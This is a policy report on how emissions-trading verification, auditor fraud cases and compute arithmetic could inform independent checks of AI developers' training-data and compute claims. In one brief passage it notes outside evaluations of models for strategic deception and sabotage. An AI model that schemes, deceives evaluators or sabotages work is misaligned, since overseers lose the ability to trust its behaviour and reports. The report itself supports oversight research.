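Most parts of the ETS have a plausible counterpart in AI training.

| Emissions trading | AI training | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring plan | Logging plan, which an authority approves before training | Developers often change the data and settings during a run |
| Weighbridge or meter | Log of the job scheduler, the software that assigns work to chips | The developer runs the software and could edit the log |
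| Fuel invoice | Chip purchases and cloud bills | The supplier may not be independent |
| Emission factor | Operations per chip-hour or per token | It varies with the model and the software |
| Site visit | Data-centre visit | A visitor can count chips but can't see what data they process |
| Sample of records | Sample of data batches, checkpoints and licences | The developer may show only the data it has declared |
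| Penalty per missing tonne | Fines for a false or missing declaration | An undeclared text has no fixed price |

A logging plan would be useful even if nobody lied, because it could set rules in advance for counting repeated text and the machines that generate answers during reinforcement learning. Without such rules, a verifier would struggle to say what an error of 5 percent means.

The rest of the approach transfers fairly well to compute. A job scheduler records which chips ran each job and for how long. At the speed the Olmo team reported, the main training stage of its larger model would appear in the log as about 780,000 chip-hours, or 1,024 chips running for 32 days. If the cloud company's bill for the same period showed 900,000 chip-hours, the verifier could ask what the other 120,000 were for. They might have gone to failed runs, unrelated experiments or training the developer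 had left out.

A verifier should trust a cloud bill this much only if the cloud company has no interest in the outcome. The European Union's rule on fuel invoices would exclude bills between two parts of one company, so it would help little with Google, which trains its models on its own chips in its own data centres. A strict reading might also exclude bills from a cloud company that has invested heavily in the developer. The verifier would then need other evidence, such as the chip manufacturer's delivery records.

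Missing records are also easier to handle for compute than for training data. When a factory's meter fails, the estimate used to fill the gap must not understate emissions. A regulator could likewise assume that every chip ran at full speed during any hour missing from the log, so a developer would gain nothing by deleting entries. But the equivalent cautious assumption for missing data records would be that the developer trained on everything it could get, which would not help a publisher find out whether its work was used.

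A visit to a data centre is much less useful to a verifier than a visit to a factory. The verifier can count the racks, compare the chips' serial numbers with purchase records and check that the scheduler covers all of them, but a rack training on pirated novels looks the same as one training on Wikipedia. For claims about data, the verifier would learn more at the offices where staff choose, buy and filter the datasets. The European Commission's emissions rules already provide for this kind of visit by requiring the verifier to decide whether to inspect headquarters and other places that handle the figures. To link the datasets to the finished weights, the verifier would still need technical methods, such as rerunning parts of the training or getting signed reports from the chips.

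An accredited verifier is better suited than any technical test to checking some claims about data. Shen and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from a model's answers whether people consented to the use of their data, or whether the workers who labelled it received the pay the developer reported. A verifier could check such claims in the same way as a coal purchase. It could take a sample of images that a developer says it licensed, look up the contract and payment for each, and ask the photographer or agency to confirm them. This would make the developer's yes-or-no answer about licensed data on the EU form much more credible.

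The timing would also have to change, and a useful system for AI would tie the check to each model's release. A cement works does roughly the same thing every year, so last year's report helps the verifier judge this year's, but a training run happens once and may use methods that the developer has never tried. Under the ETS calendar, a verifier could take until the end of March 2027 to approve the figures for a run that ended in January 2026, and by then the developer might have replaced the model.

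Automation could speed up parts of verification. Under the EU's 2025 amendment, an airline's report on its aircraft's non-CO2 climate effects counts as verified if an official or approved computer system fills it in and the airline doesn't alter the data. A developer's scheduler could likewise send its records straight to a regulator, but somebody would first have to establish that the developer hadn't tampered with the scheduler.

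### Why a percentage threshold fails for content

Suppose a developer declares ten trillion tokens of training data and a regulator adopts the 5 percent threshold. An error of less than 500 billion tokens would fall below it. At 2 percent, the limit would be 200 billion. If a book is 125,000 tokens long, 500 billion tokens is four million books. Pirated copies of 200,000 novels of that length would take up 25 billion tokens, or 0.25 percent of the data. A test set of 10,000 questions, each 200 tokens long, would take up 2 million tokens, or 0.00002 percent.

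A percentage measure of error works for emissions because one tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm and costs the same as any other. A 1 percent error in a cement works' report matters about half as much as a 2 percent error, whichever chimney it came from. The harm from undeclared training text depends on which text it is. A developer that left out a billion tokens of harmless web pages would mislead hardly anyone, but one that left out the 2 million tokens of test questions could be reporting worthless scores for its model.

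Sampling has the same problem. A verifier picking passages at random from the full training data would need about 1,200 for a 95 percent chance of finding one from the pirated novels, and about 15 million for the same chance of finding one of the test questions. Searching the whole dataset for the known questions would be far more practical. Both methods depend on the developer handing over the data it actually used, including any part it has reason to hide.

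For total compute, it makes sense to define a material error as a percentage, except near legal limits. A developer that reported 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the true figure was 1.01 × 10²⁵ would be off by about 3 percent, but the correct figure would put its model over the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. The emissions rules already cover such cases by counting an error as material if it could change how the authority treats the report.

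If a regulator set the threshold for content at zero, a verifier would have to fail nearly every honest developer, because almost any large collection of web pages contains stray copies of test questions and book chapters. The ETS rules on small sources suggest a better approach. At the 400,000-tonne cement works, the operator can classify sources as minimal if together they emit less than 8,000 tonnes a year. It can then estimate those emissions instead of measuring them, but it must still report them.

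Applied to AI, this would require developers to declare every dataset they deliberately obtained, however small, though they could give rough sizes for the small ones. Omitting a pirated library would then be a material misstatement regardless of its share of the tokens, but omitting a stray copy of a chapter in a web archive would not. The Commission's form for training summaries is more lenient because it lets developers leave small public datasets unnamed.

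### What exists for AI

Two matching New York bills, the State Senate's *S. 10373* (May 2026) and the State Assembly's *A. 11636* (July 2026), come closest to an accreditation scheme for AI verifiers. They would require "large frontier developers", the companies behind the most advanced models, to hire an outside verifier every year. The verifier would report whether the company had followed its own frontier AI framework, the document that sets out how it manages catastrophic risks, and whether the company's statements about those risks were consistent with the verifier's findings.

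As in emissions trading, the developer would choose and pay the verifier. The payment couldn't depend on the result, and neither side could have a financial stake in the other. From 2029, the developer would have to choose a firm that a state office had accredited for its expertise and its handling of conflicts of interest. The office could also bar the verifier's staff from taking a job with a developer for some time afterwards. If a developer broke these rules, the attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

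The bills have weaker disclosure rules than the EU system. Under the EU system, a cement works has to send its verifier's report to the authority every year. In New York, the developer would keep the full report for at least five years and show it to the state office or the attorney general on request. The public would get a summary without trade secrets or security details, and the state could refuse public records requests for the full report. The bills don't set a materiality threshold or define a level of assurance, though the state office would decide how much access verifiers get and how much their reports must contain.

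Neither bill mentions training data. A verifier would review a claim about training only if the developer had put it in its framework or relied on it in a statement about catastrophic risk. For example, if a company wrote in its framework that it removes instructions for making dangerous viruses from its training data, the verifier would have to check that claim and could demand any material it reasonably needed to do so. It would not normally check a claim about copyrighted novels.

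*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes something closer to degrees of assurance, with four AI Assurance Levels that range from audits over a limited period to continuous checks that should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. The levels fill a gap in the New York bills, under which a quick reading of documents and a months-long investigation could both end in a favourable report. They concern a company's claims about safety and security in general, so an auditor would still need a specific assignment and access to the data to vouch for a claim about what a model was trained on.

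Some developers have voluntarily let outsiders examine their work. In May 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the part of an Anthropic risk report that deals with AI automating research and development. METR worked from documents, and its evidence included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). An emissions verifier could not approve an operator's report using only the report and the operator's answers, because it has to trace the figures back to the original records.

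METR tries to mark where its conclusions rest on evidence outsiders can't see. Readers still have to trust its account of that evidence, whereas an emissions verifier has to show the authority its working file on request.

Since the launch of GPT-4, OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints before it releases a model. It describes its work with independent laboratories as open-ended testing, in which each team uses its own methods to assess a particular capability. These tests are too narrow to check claims about training data. A team assessing a model's hacking ability could write an honest and complete report without discovering that the training data included a pirated library.

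OpenAI had outside testers examine GPT-5 for risks such as deception, hacking and help with laboratory work. Neither this testing nor METR's review is about training data. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception and sabotage, which compared the model with recent OpenAI models and with checkpoints from before its release. Those checkpoints are part of the training record, but the tests measure how they behave and do not certify what data produced them. Apollo has also publicly called for outside assessments of training runs.

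## How truthful paid verifiers are: a field experiment and the record of fraud

A cement works in the EU chooses and pays its own verifier, and an AI developer would do the same under the New York bills. To find out how honest verifiers are, someone has to repeat their measurements, because a false approval looks just like a true one. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, did this at factories in Gujarat, in western India. They also tested whether auditors became more honest when the factories no longer chose or paid them.

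### The audit market in Gujarat

The Gujarat High Court created the audit system in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each year, a plant that could pollute heavily had to hire a private audit firm. The auditors spent about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, sampled its wastewater and chimney gases, and sent their report to the plant and the state's pollution board. The board could fine or close a plant that exceeded pollution limits.

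The safeguards were strict on paper. Audit teams needed recertification every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. An audit firm had to give up a client after three years, whereas the EU emissions rules require replacing only the lead auditor, after five years. A firm that filed a false report could lose its certification.

Audit prices suggested that auditors were skipping some of the work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but Duflo and colleagues estimated that the visits and laboratory tests for a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors could make a profit only by leaving out some of the tests and inventing the readings.

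The researchers sent engineers from independent colleges, unannounced, to plants in the ordinary system to repeat the auditors' measurements. For dust from boiler chimneys, the auditors had reported 7 percent of plants over the legal limit, while the engineers found 59 percent over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' dust readings lay between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the engineers'. A reading just under the limit made a plant look compliant without making it look suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that the plant was within the limit.

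### Four changes at once

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly chose 233 to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the ordinary ones. The new rules changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the tests and a small profit.
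- The college engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, from 29 in every 100 readings to about 5. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so honest firms signing up for the trial can't explain the improvement. Some auditors still cheated. Under the new rules, 39 percent of auditors' dust readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the engineers' readings.

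Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants in the comparison group. A standard deviation measures how widely the readings varied. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues limited the influence of the highest readings, the estimate dropped to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

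The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The board threatened closure or cut off power in over 70 percent of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where they found less than one and a half times the limit. For AI, this suggests that honest verifiers would change what developers do only if a regulator acts on their reports.

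The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. Testing each separately would have required many more plants. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor who was paid more but faced no repeat measurements could go on inventing readings. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some repeat measurements. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped when pay for accuracy began, which is one clue about the separate effects. But that change happened everywhere at once, so something else could have caused the jump.

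The trial also lasted only two years. Over a longer period, the engineers might have begun colluding with the auditors they were checking. Roughly three in ten plants submitted no audit in a given year under either set of rules, a problem that better auditors don't solve.

### Honest errors in Beijing and Hubei

Some wrong figures are honest mistakes. China ran trial carbon markets in several cities and provinces before it opened a national one. For two of them, Beijing and Hubei province, researchers compared the emissions that organisations first reported with the figures that verifiers later found. The data covered 403 organisations in Beijing, including universities and hospitals, and 63 industrial firms in Hubei.

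In Beijing, the average gap shrank from 17 percent for 2012 to 4 percent for 2014 and 2015. In Hubei, it was 6 percent for 2014 and 5 percent for 2015, a difference that could be due to chance. Beijing's 17 percent gap is more than three times the error that the EU's materiality threshold allows a smaller plant.

The researchers read 1,612 Beijing verification reports, in which verifiers had found an average of 3.7 errors per organisation for 2012 and 1.9 for 2015. Many of the errors came from carelessness or misunderstanding the rules. Staff misread meters or left out equipment, and mistakes in converting units made a few totals up to a thousand times too high.

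The gap more likely shrank because organisations learned to count their emissions than because verifiers began accepting whatever their clients wrote. Beijing's government chose and paid the verifiers for the first three years, and the gap had already narrowed by the time organisations had to hire their own for the 2015 reports. Organisations that switched verifiers that year did not move to more lenient ones. The city also paid for a second verifier to visit about a third of the organisations, and found no manipulation.

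This is weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial. It includes only one year in which organisations paid their own verifiers, and the researchers had no measurements of their own to compare with the verified figures. If an organisation and its verifier had agreed on the same false number, the gap would have been zero.

An AI regulator should expect many honest errors in the first few years, for instance over whether to count a repeated document once or each time it appears. If the regulator treated these errors as fraud, developers would have a reason to declare as little as possible.

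### Forged coal tests in China's national market

China's national carbon market opened in July 2021. It covered only the power sector, which produced 40 percent of the country's carbon dioxide, according to S&P Global. A power station's emissions depend on both the weight and the carbon content of the coal it burns, so an operator can understate them by sending the laboratory an unrepresentative sample or altering the result.

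In March 2022, China's environment ministry published cases of both. It accused firms of forging test reports, making false coal samples and writing distorted conclusions, according to South China Morning Post's *China's environment ministry slams firms for falsifying carbon data*. They included consultancies and other service firms that were supposed to help power companies produce reliable figures. One of them, Qingdao Xinuo, said it had checked records of coal tests, but some of the companies had no such records (China Daily, 2022).

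The false samples and the invented check call for different remedies. If a laboratory honestly analyses the wrong coal, a verifier can trace every figure back to a genuine laboratory report and still approve a false total. The verifier would have to take its own sample from the coal yard to discover the error. Similarly, an AI developer could hash a clean dataset and show it to inspectors but never train on it. At Qingdao Xinuo, the verifier itself had failed, and anyone could have discovered this by asking the power companies for the missing test records.

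The ministry asked local authorities to investigate further and planned random inspections, but it did not say how it had punished the firms. According to Sustainable Investor, the maximum fine for false reporting under the 2021 rules was 30,000 yuan, although a company that failed to correct its report could also lose allowances. At the market price at the time, about 60 yuan per tonne, 30,000 yuan would have bought allowances for 500 tonnes of emissions, while a large coal-fired power station emits millions of tonnes a year.

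### German credits for projects in China

Between 2020 and 2025, Germany let fuel suppliers meet part of their legal duty to cut emissions by buying credits for "upstream" reductions. These are cuts made before crude oil reaches a refinery, for example by capturing gas that an oil field would otherwise burn. Semafor's *A $5B German scandal is driving green firms out of business* explains that the projects could be anywhere in the world as long as someone had verified and audited them. Most of the projects were in China.

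The German Environment Agency (UBA) approved the Chinese projects without checking them itself. According to a paper from the Bundestag, the German parliament, the agency explained that it had trusted the verifiers. The same paper says some of the projects existed only in documents. The newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported on the problem in December 2023. DW's *How a Chinese firm ran a billion-euro carbon credit scam* (2024) describes an investigation with the broadcaster ZDF in which journalists judged that dozens of approved projects were probably fake.

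UBA then hired an international law firm with a partner in China. The lawyers found grounds for suspicion in 45 of the 66 Chinese projects, according to a second Bundestag paper. In September 2024, UBA refused to issue credits for eight projects, which together claimed 215,000 tonnes of reductions. The agency has since revoked credits from 30 projects that claimed 2.1 million tonnes. *Carbon Credits*, a trade site, reports in *ExxonMobil Hit as Germany Revokes 2.1 Million Carbon Credits From Chinese Projects* that six of those decisions are final and that investigations into the other 24 projects continue.

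In 2024, Berlin prosecutors had the offices of three German verification firms searched. They are investigating 17 managers and employees of such firms on suspicion of fraud. According to UBA, the suspects are thought to have deceived its staff about whether projects existed or qualified for credits. In its own report, the agency blames Beijing Karbon, a Chinese consultancy, for making projects look genuine.

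The two accusations describe different failures. If the consultancy fooled the verifiers, they needed better ways to inspect the sites. If the verifiers knew the projects were fake, better inspection methods would not have helped, because they would not have wanted to use them.

UBA also found that documents, satellite images and remote checks often failed to reveal misuse, so it asked project operators to allow on-site inspections. An AI verifier that sees only the documents a developer chooses to send would have similar difficulty detecting false claims.

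Clean Energy Wire's *German environment minister promises better fraud prevention* reports that Germany stopped registering new projects in 2024, and the Center on Global Energy Policy lists the scheme as discontinued. Buyers can lose money on revoked credits even if they bought in good faith. A company that relies on a certified dataset or model could face a similar loss if the certificate proved false.

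### When the United Nations suspended auditors

Regulators can also find weak verifiers by inspecting the verifiers themselves. The Clean Development Mechanism, under the Kyoto Protocol, let projects in developing countries earn credits for cutting emissions and sell those credits to buyers in richer countries. The projects paid private auditors to check that each project qualified and that its figures were correct.

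The United Nations board in charge of the scheme suspended three of its biggest auditors: Norway's DNV in November 2008, the British arm of SGS in September 2009 and Germany's TÜV SÜD in March 2010. The board objected to how they worked, including their internal reviews and the qualifications of the staff they assigned, but did not accuse them of inventing emission cuts. It let all three resume work within months.

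Suspension threatens all of an auditor's business in the scheme, whereas refusing to approve a report risks only one client. The threat of suspension can therefore outweigh the temptation to please a client, if the supervisor inspects often enough and is willing to suspend a large firm. Suspending a firm could be difficult in AI, because if only two or three were able to examine a frontier training run, the loss of one could delay every developer's next release.

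### Accurate readings that still mislead

A correct measurement can still mislead if the company knows when it will take place. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution while the test lasted. The instruments measured the exhaust correctly, but the cars polluted far more on the road. In May 2025, a German court convicted four former managers of fraud, sending two to prison and giving two suspended sentences, according to The Daily Climate's *Volkswagen executives convicted in emissions fraud as fallout from diesel scandal continues*. Gujarat's auditors also arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could switch on its filters for the day.

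Nobody had to falsify anything to profit from the gas HFC-23, which factories produce as waste when they make the refrigerant HCFC-22. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, one tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and a factory could earn that many credits by destroying it. A factory that made 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant and 300 tonnes of HFC-23 would earn about 3.5 million credits for destroying the waste, worth €35 million at €10 each. This was far more than the cost of destroying the gas, and it could exceed the revenue from selling the refrigerant.

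Factories therefore had a reason to produce more waste gas and then destroy it. The United Nations limited the credits based on each factory's past output and waste rate, but some factories seemed to produce HFC-23 up to the limit and less when they could not earn credits. In Russia, under a related scheme with weaker limits, factories sharply increased their output of the gas once they could earn credits for destroying more. The factories did destroy the gas, as they said, and an auditor could have measured every tonne correctly, but much of it would never have existed without the credits.

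Accurate monitoring reports helped researchers discover that production rose and fell with the scheme's rules. Replacing the auditors would not have solved the problem, which lay in what the scheme paid for. The EU barred HFC-23 credits from its emissions market from May 2013.

Rules on training could have the same effect. A developer might stop a training run at 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to stay below the AI Act's threshold, then improve the model in ways that take little further computation. The threshold would then no longer separate the most capable models from the rest. Only lawmakers could correct this, because the developer's report would be accurate and a verifier would confirm it.

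### What exposed frauds can't tell us

A list of scandals can't show how common fraud is, because journalists and prosecutors look where they already suspect something. The 45 suspicious projects out of 66 all involved one type of credit from one country. The EU's emissions market covers more than 10,000 installations. If investigators exposed 100 false reports there in one year, that would be about 1 percent, but the true share could be much higher because successful frauds stay hidden. We also hear little about verifiers who quietly make a client correct its figures.

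The European Commission has reported that, in the EU market, companies responsible for more than 99 percent of covered emissions surrender enough allowances to match their verified emissions. A plant whose verifier approved a total 10 percent too low would still count as fully compliant, so this rate doesn't measure how accurate the verifiers are. Finding their error rate would require choosing plants at random and measuring their emissions again, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

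Dialogue Earth's *Better data key to success of China carbon market* acknowledges major frauds in the EU market's early years but credits the market with quickly introducing effective controls. Two of the best-known frauds did not involve emissions reports. Traders collected value-added tax on allowances and disappeared without paying it to the state, and thieves broke into electronic accounts and stole allowances. Counting these as failures of verification would make the verifiers look worse than they were.

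There are also good reasons not to apply Gujarat's figure of 29 percent to Europe. Gujarat's pollution board considered the audits unreliable and hardly used them, so an auditor had little reason to expect anyone to notice an invented reading. EU verifiers are inspected every year and can compare fuel figures with invoices, while Gujarat's auditors had no invoices to check dust readings against. The trial does show that certification, rotation and the threat of losing a licence can fail when they are rarely enforced.

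Verifiers sometimes stop bad projects. In December 2025, the carbon-credit organisation Verra (2025) rejected four projects in China after verifiers could not confirm that the authorities had authorised them. It also opened reviews of 45 others. Clients normally pay the verifiers in such programmes too, so being paid by the client doesn't always lead a verifier to approve a project.

### Remedies for verifiers of training claims

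The state office proposed in the New York bills could adopt much of the Gujarat package. It could collect a fee from each developer, assign the verifier and pay the verifier regardless of what it finds. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited company hired its own auditor, so Beijing's early system, in which the city assigned and paid verifiers, was unusual. Beijing later chose a cheaper method, letting organisations hire their own verifiers and spending public money on second checks.

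Random assignment would be harder in AI because few firms could examine a frontier training run. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year and hundreds of plants. With so few verifiers, the same verifier and developer would be paired repeatedly, and the verifier might hope to sell the developer other services. The state office could forbid such sales. Verifiers also need time to learn how a developer's systems work, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for more than a year when audits are complicated.

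A second check is possible only if the evidence still exists. In Gujarat, the engineers could return within days and take another sample from the same pipe, but a training run can't be sampled again once it ends. The developer would have to keep the training record, and publishing hash commitments during the run would stop it from altering the files between the two visits. A second verifier could then recount the chip-hours or re-examine the licences for the same thousand images.

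Paying verifiers for accuracy has a weakness for checking training data that it didn't have in Gujarat, where the engineers took their own samples and a dishonest plant couldn't choose what they measured. If a developer left a pirated library out of the record it gave to two AI verifiers, both would miss it and their reports would agree, so a bonus for agreement would reward them for the error.

Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, in which whoever pays the auditor secretly changes something and then checks whether the auditor reports it. A regulator could adapt this by arranging with a developer to plant a few undeclared books or false licences in the files the verifier receives. A verifier that missed them would lose pay or accreditation. This would measure how carefully verifiers search the files they are given, even when nobody knows what other errors the files contain.

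## Checking compute figures by arithmetic, chip counts and electricity

An outsider can estimate the compute used in a finished training run either from the size of the model and its training data or from the number of chips and how long they ran. If a developer publishes both sets of figures, the two estimates should roughly agree.

### Two formulas

The first method counts operations. To process one token, the software multiplies each weight by a number from the previous layer of the model and adds the result to a running total, which takes 2 FLOP per weight. Training then needs a second pass in the opposite direction. For each weight, one multiplication and one addition carry the error back to the previous layer, and another pair calculates how much that weight contributed to the error. That adds 4 FLOP, for a total of 6:

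training compute ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its weights into groups, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. For these models, the formula uses only the active weights, meaning those that process a given token.

The formula leaves out the work of relating each token to the others in the text, so it underestimates the compute used to train on very long documents. This work grows with the length of the text. In a standard model that represents each token with 8,000 numbers, it equals the rest of the work when the text reaches about 96,000 tokens.

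The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × running time × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed comes from the manufacturer's data sheet. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, a common format in training. Utilisation, the share of that peak the chips achieve, is always well below 100 percent because chips wait for data from memory or other chips, and because hardware fails. The developer can measure utilisation, but an outsider usually has to guess it.

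### DeepSeek-V3 as a test case

The Chinese company DeepSeek published enough figures to try both methods on DeepSeek-V3, which it released in December 2024. The model has 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The first formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

DeepSeek also reported 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. The Next Platform's *How Did DeepSeek Train Its AI Model On A Lot Less* assumes that the H800 matches the H100 except in a high-precision format, so 989 trillion operations per second is a reasonable peak speed. At that speed throughout, the chips could have done 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The first result is 33 percent of this maximum, which is a believable utilisation.

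The same check works for two other models. The software developer Simon Willison gives the chip-hours and tokens for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and the chip-hours for Olmo 3 can be calculated from the training speed its team reported.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Olmo 3 32B, main stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active weights | 37 billion | 405 billion | 32 billion |
| Tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15 trillion | 5.5 trillion |
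| 6 × weights × tokens | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Chip-hours | 2.79 million | 30.84 million | 0.78 million |
| Ceiling at 989 trillion per second | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Implied utilisation | 33% | 33% | 38% |

The check can expose a large error. If DeepSeek had claimed that all 671 billion weights were active, the first formula would have given 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times what the chips could do. A claim of 50 trillion tokens would also have exceeded that limit.

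Smaller errors are harder to detect, partly because the peak speed depends on the number format. DeepSeek did some of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, according to Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, and an H100 is twice as fast with those. At the 8-bit peak, the implied utilisation falls to 17 percent. One estimate in *artemium's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, assumed an 8-bit peak of 1,400 trillion operations per second and 40 percent utilisation. With the same chip-hours, those assumptions give 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 70 percent more than the first formula. *How Efficient Is DeepSeek V3?*, by Baobao Algorithm Notes, counts the operations layer by layer and puts utilisation at around 37 percent.

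Agreement between the two methods shows that the figures are plausible together, but not that they are complete. If DeepSeek had trained on 20 trillion tokens and declared 14.8 trillion, the true utilisation would have been 45 percent. That is also believable, so the check would not have revealed the missing tokens. A developer could also leave an entire training stage out of both figures, and the two would still match.

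### The dispute over DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek multiplied the chip-hours it used by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour to get $5.576 million. Willison concluded that it was now possible to train a model close to the best of 2024 for less than $6 million. But heise online's *DeepSeek* cited reports that the company had access to tens of thousands of chips, including H100s that American export rules barred it from buying, and said $5.6 million was probably a small part of the total bill.

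Both accounts can be true. The 2,048 chips would have needed about 57 days for the declared run, and a company with 20 times as many chips could have used the rest for other work. DeepSeek said that its figure covered only the official training run and left out earlier research and experiments. The $2 rental rate was also hypothetical, and The Next Platform did not know whether it was the going rate in China.

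The arithmetic makes DeepSeek's low figure for the final run more credible. Llama 3.1 405B took 11 times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek's model on almost the same number of tokens, and it has 11 times as many active weights. DeepSeek's design therefore explains nearly all of the difference in chip-hours, so there is no need to suppose that the company hid any. But nobody can calculate from the published figures how many failed runs came first or what the whole project cost.

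### What the European Commission tells developers to count

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to estimate training compute for the AI Act. They don't bind developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Developers can use either formula or another method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30 percent. They must count 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally.

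Since companies reserve chips long before a large run, the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before training starts. If the estimate is above 10²⁵ FLOP, their notification should give the figure to two significant digits and explain the method. If it is below, they must keep track of the total even after release, because further training by the same developer counts towards the same model.

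The general rule for this total is to include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

| Counts | Need not count |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later stages such as fine-tuning | Tests of the finished model |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any earlier model whose weights the developer merged or started from | Training the parent model used in distillation |
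| | Training auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers |
| | Experiments that only taught the staff something |
| | Repeating calculations to save memory |

These rules settle some of the ambiguities in developers' own figures. If the answers from Olmo 3's reinforcement learning had stayed private, compute from all 28 machines would count towards the 10²⁵ threshold, not only compute from the 8 that updated the weights. For models that don't pose systemic risk, however, the guidelines define training compute as only the operations that directly contribute to updating the weights, so two correct figures for the same model can differ.

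The rule on discarded samples can determine whether a model exceeds the threshold. A model with 30 billion weights might train on 15 trillion tokens, 2 trillion of them generated by a larger model with 400 billion active weights. Training the smaller model takes 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Generating text requires only the forward pass, at 2 FLOP per weight per token, so the 2 trillion tokens take another 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But if the developer kept only one generated token in ten, counting the discarded tokens raises the generation compute to 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which exceeds the threshold by itself. The developer could apparently remove all the generation compute from the total by publishing the synthetic text, without changing the model.

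One of the Commission's examples shows why a verifier should use both formulas. To justify its lower threshold, the Commission estimated the compute of eight unnamed models. For a language model with 1 billion weights, it multiplied 370,000 H100 chip-hours by an assumed utilisation of 50 percent and got 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. By the first formula, that much compute would mean training on about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as for any other language model on the list. More likely, the chips ran at much lower utilisation or spent some of the hours on other work, such as running a larger model whose outputs were used to train the small one.

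### A 30 percent margin near the threshold

A developer that reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP with an error of up to 30 percent may have used anywhere from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵. With that margin of error, any estimate between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ leaves it unclear whether the model is above the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU tolerates far less error in emissions reports, where the materiality threshold is 5 percent or lower.

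The assumed utilisation rate alone can determine whether a compute estimate crosses the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Seven million H100 chip-hours come to 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 38 percent utilisation and 1.05 × 10²⁵ at 42 percent. A developer wanting to avoid the extra duties could pick the lower rate and give a respectable reason for it. The guidelines ask developers to document their assumptions, so the AI Office could demand the measured utilisation from the training logs.

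This problem mainly affects models of moderate size, since an error of 30 percent doesn't change the legal status of a model at 10²⁶ FLOP. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ FLOP in the following months.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if its own training uses more than a third of the original model's compute. For DeepSeek-V3, a third is 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to train on roughly 5 trillion more tokens. If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for others. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently this large. Most companies that fine-tune a model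 therefore don't have to publish a summary of the data they added.

### Evidence from outside the company

All these calculations start from the developer's own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the rules in the EU, the United States and Britain and found no independent technical mechanism for checking reported compute in any of them. Chip sellers' and cloud companies' records, electricity use and satellite images provide some evidence that the developer doesn't control.

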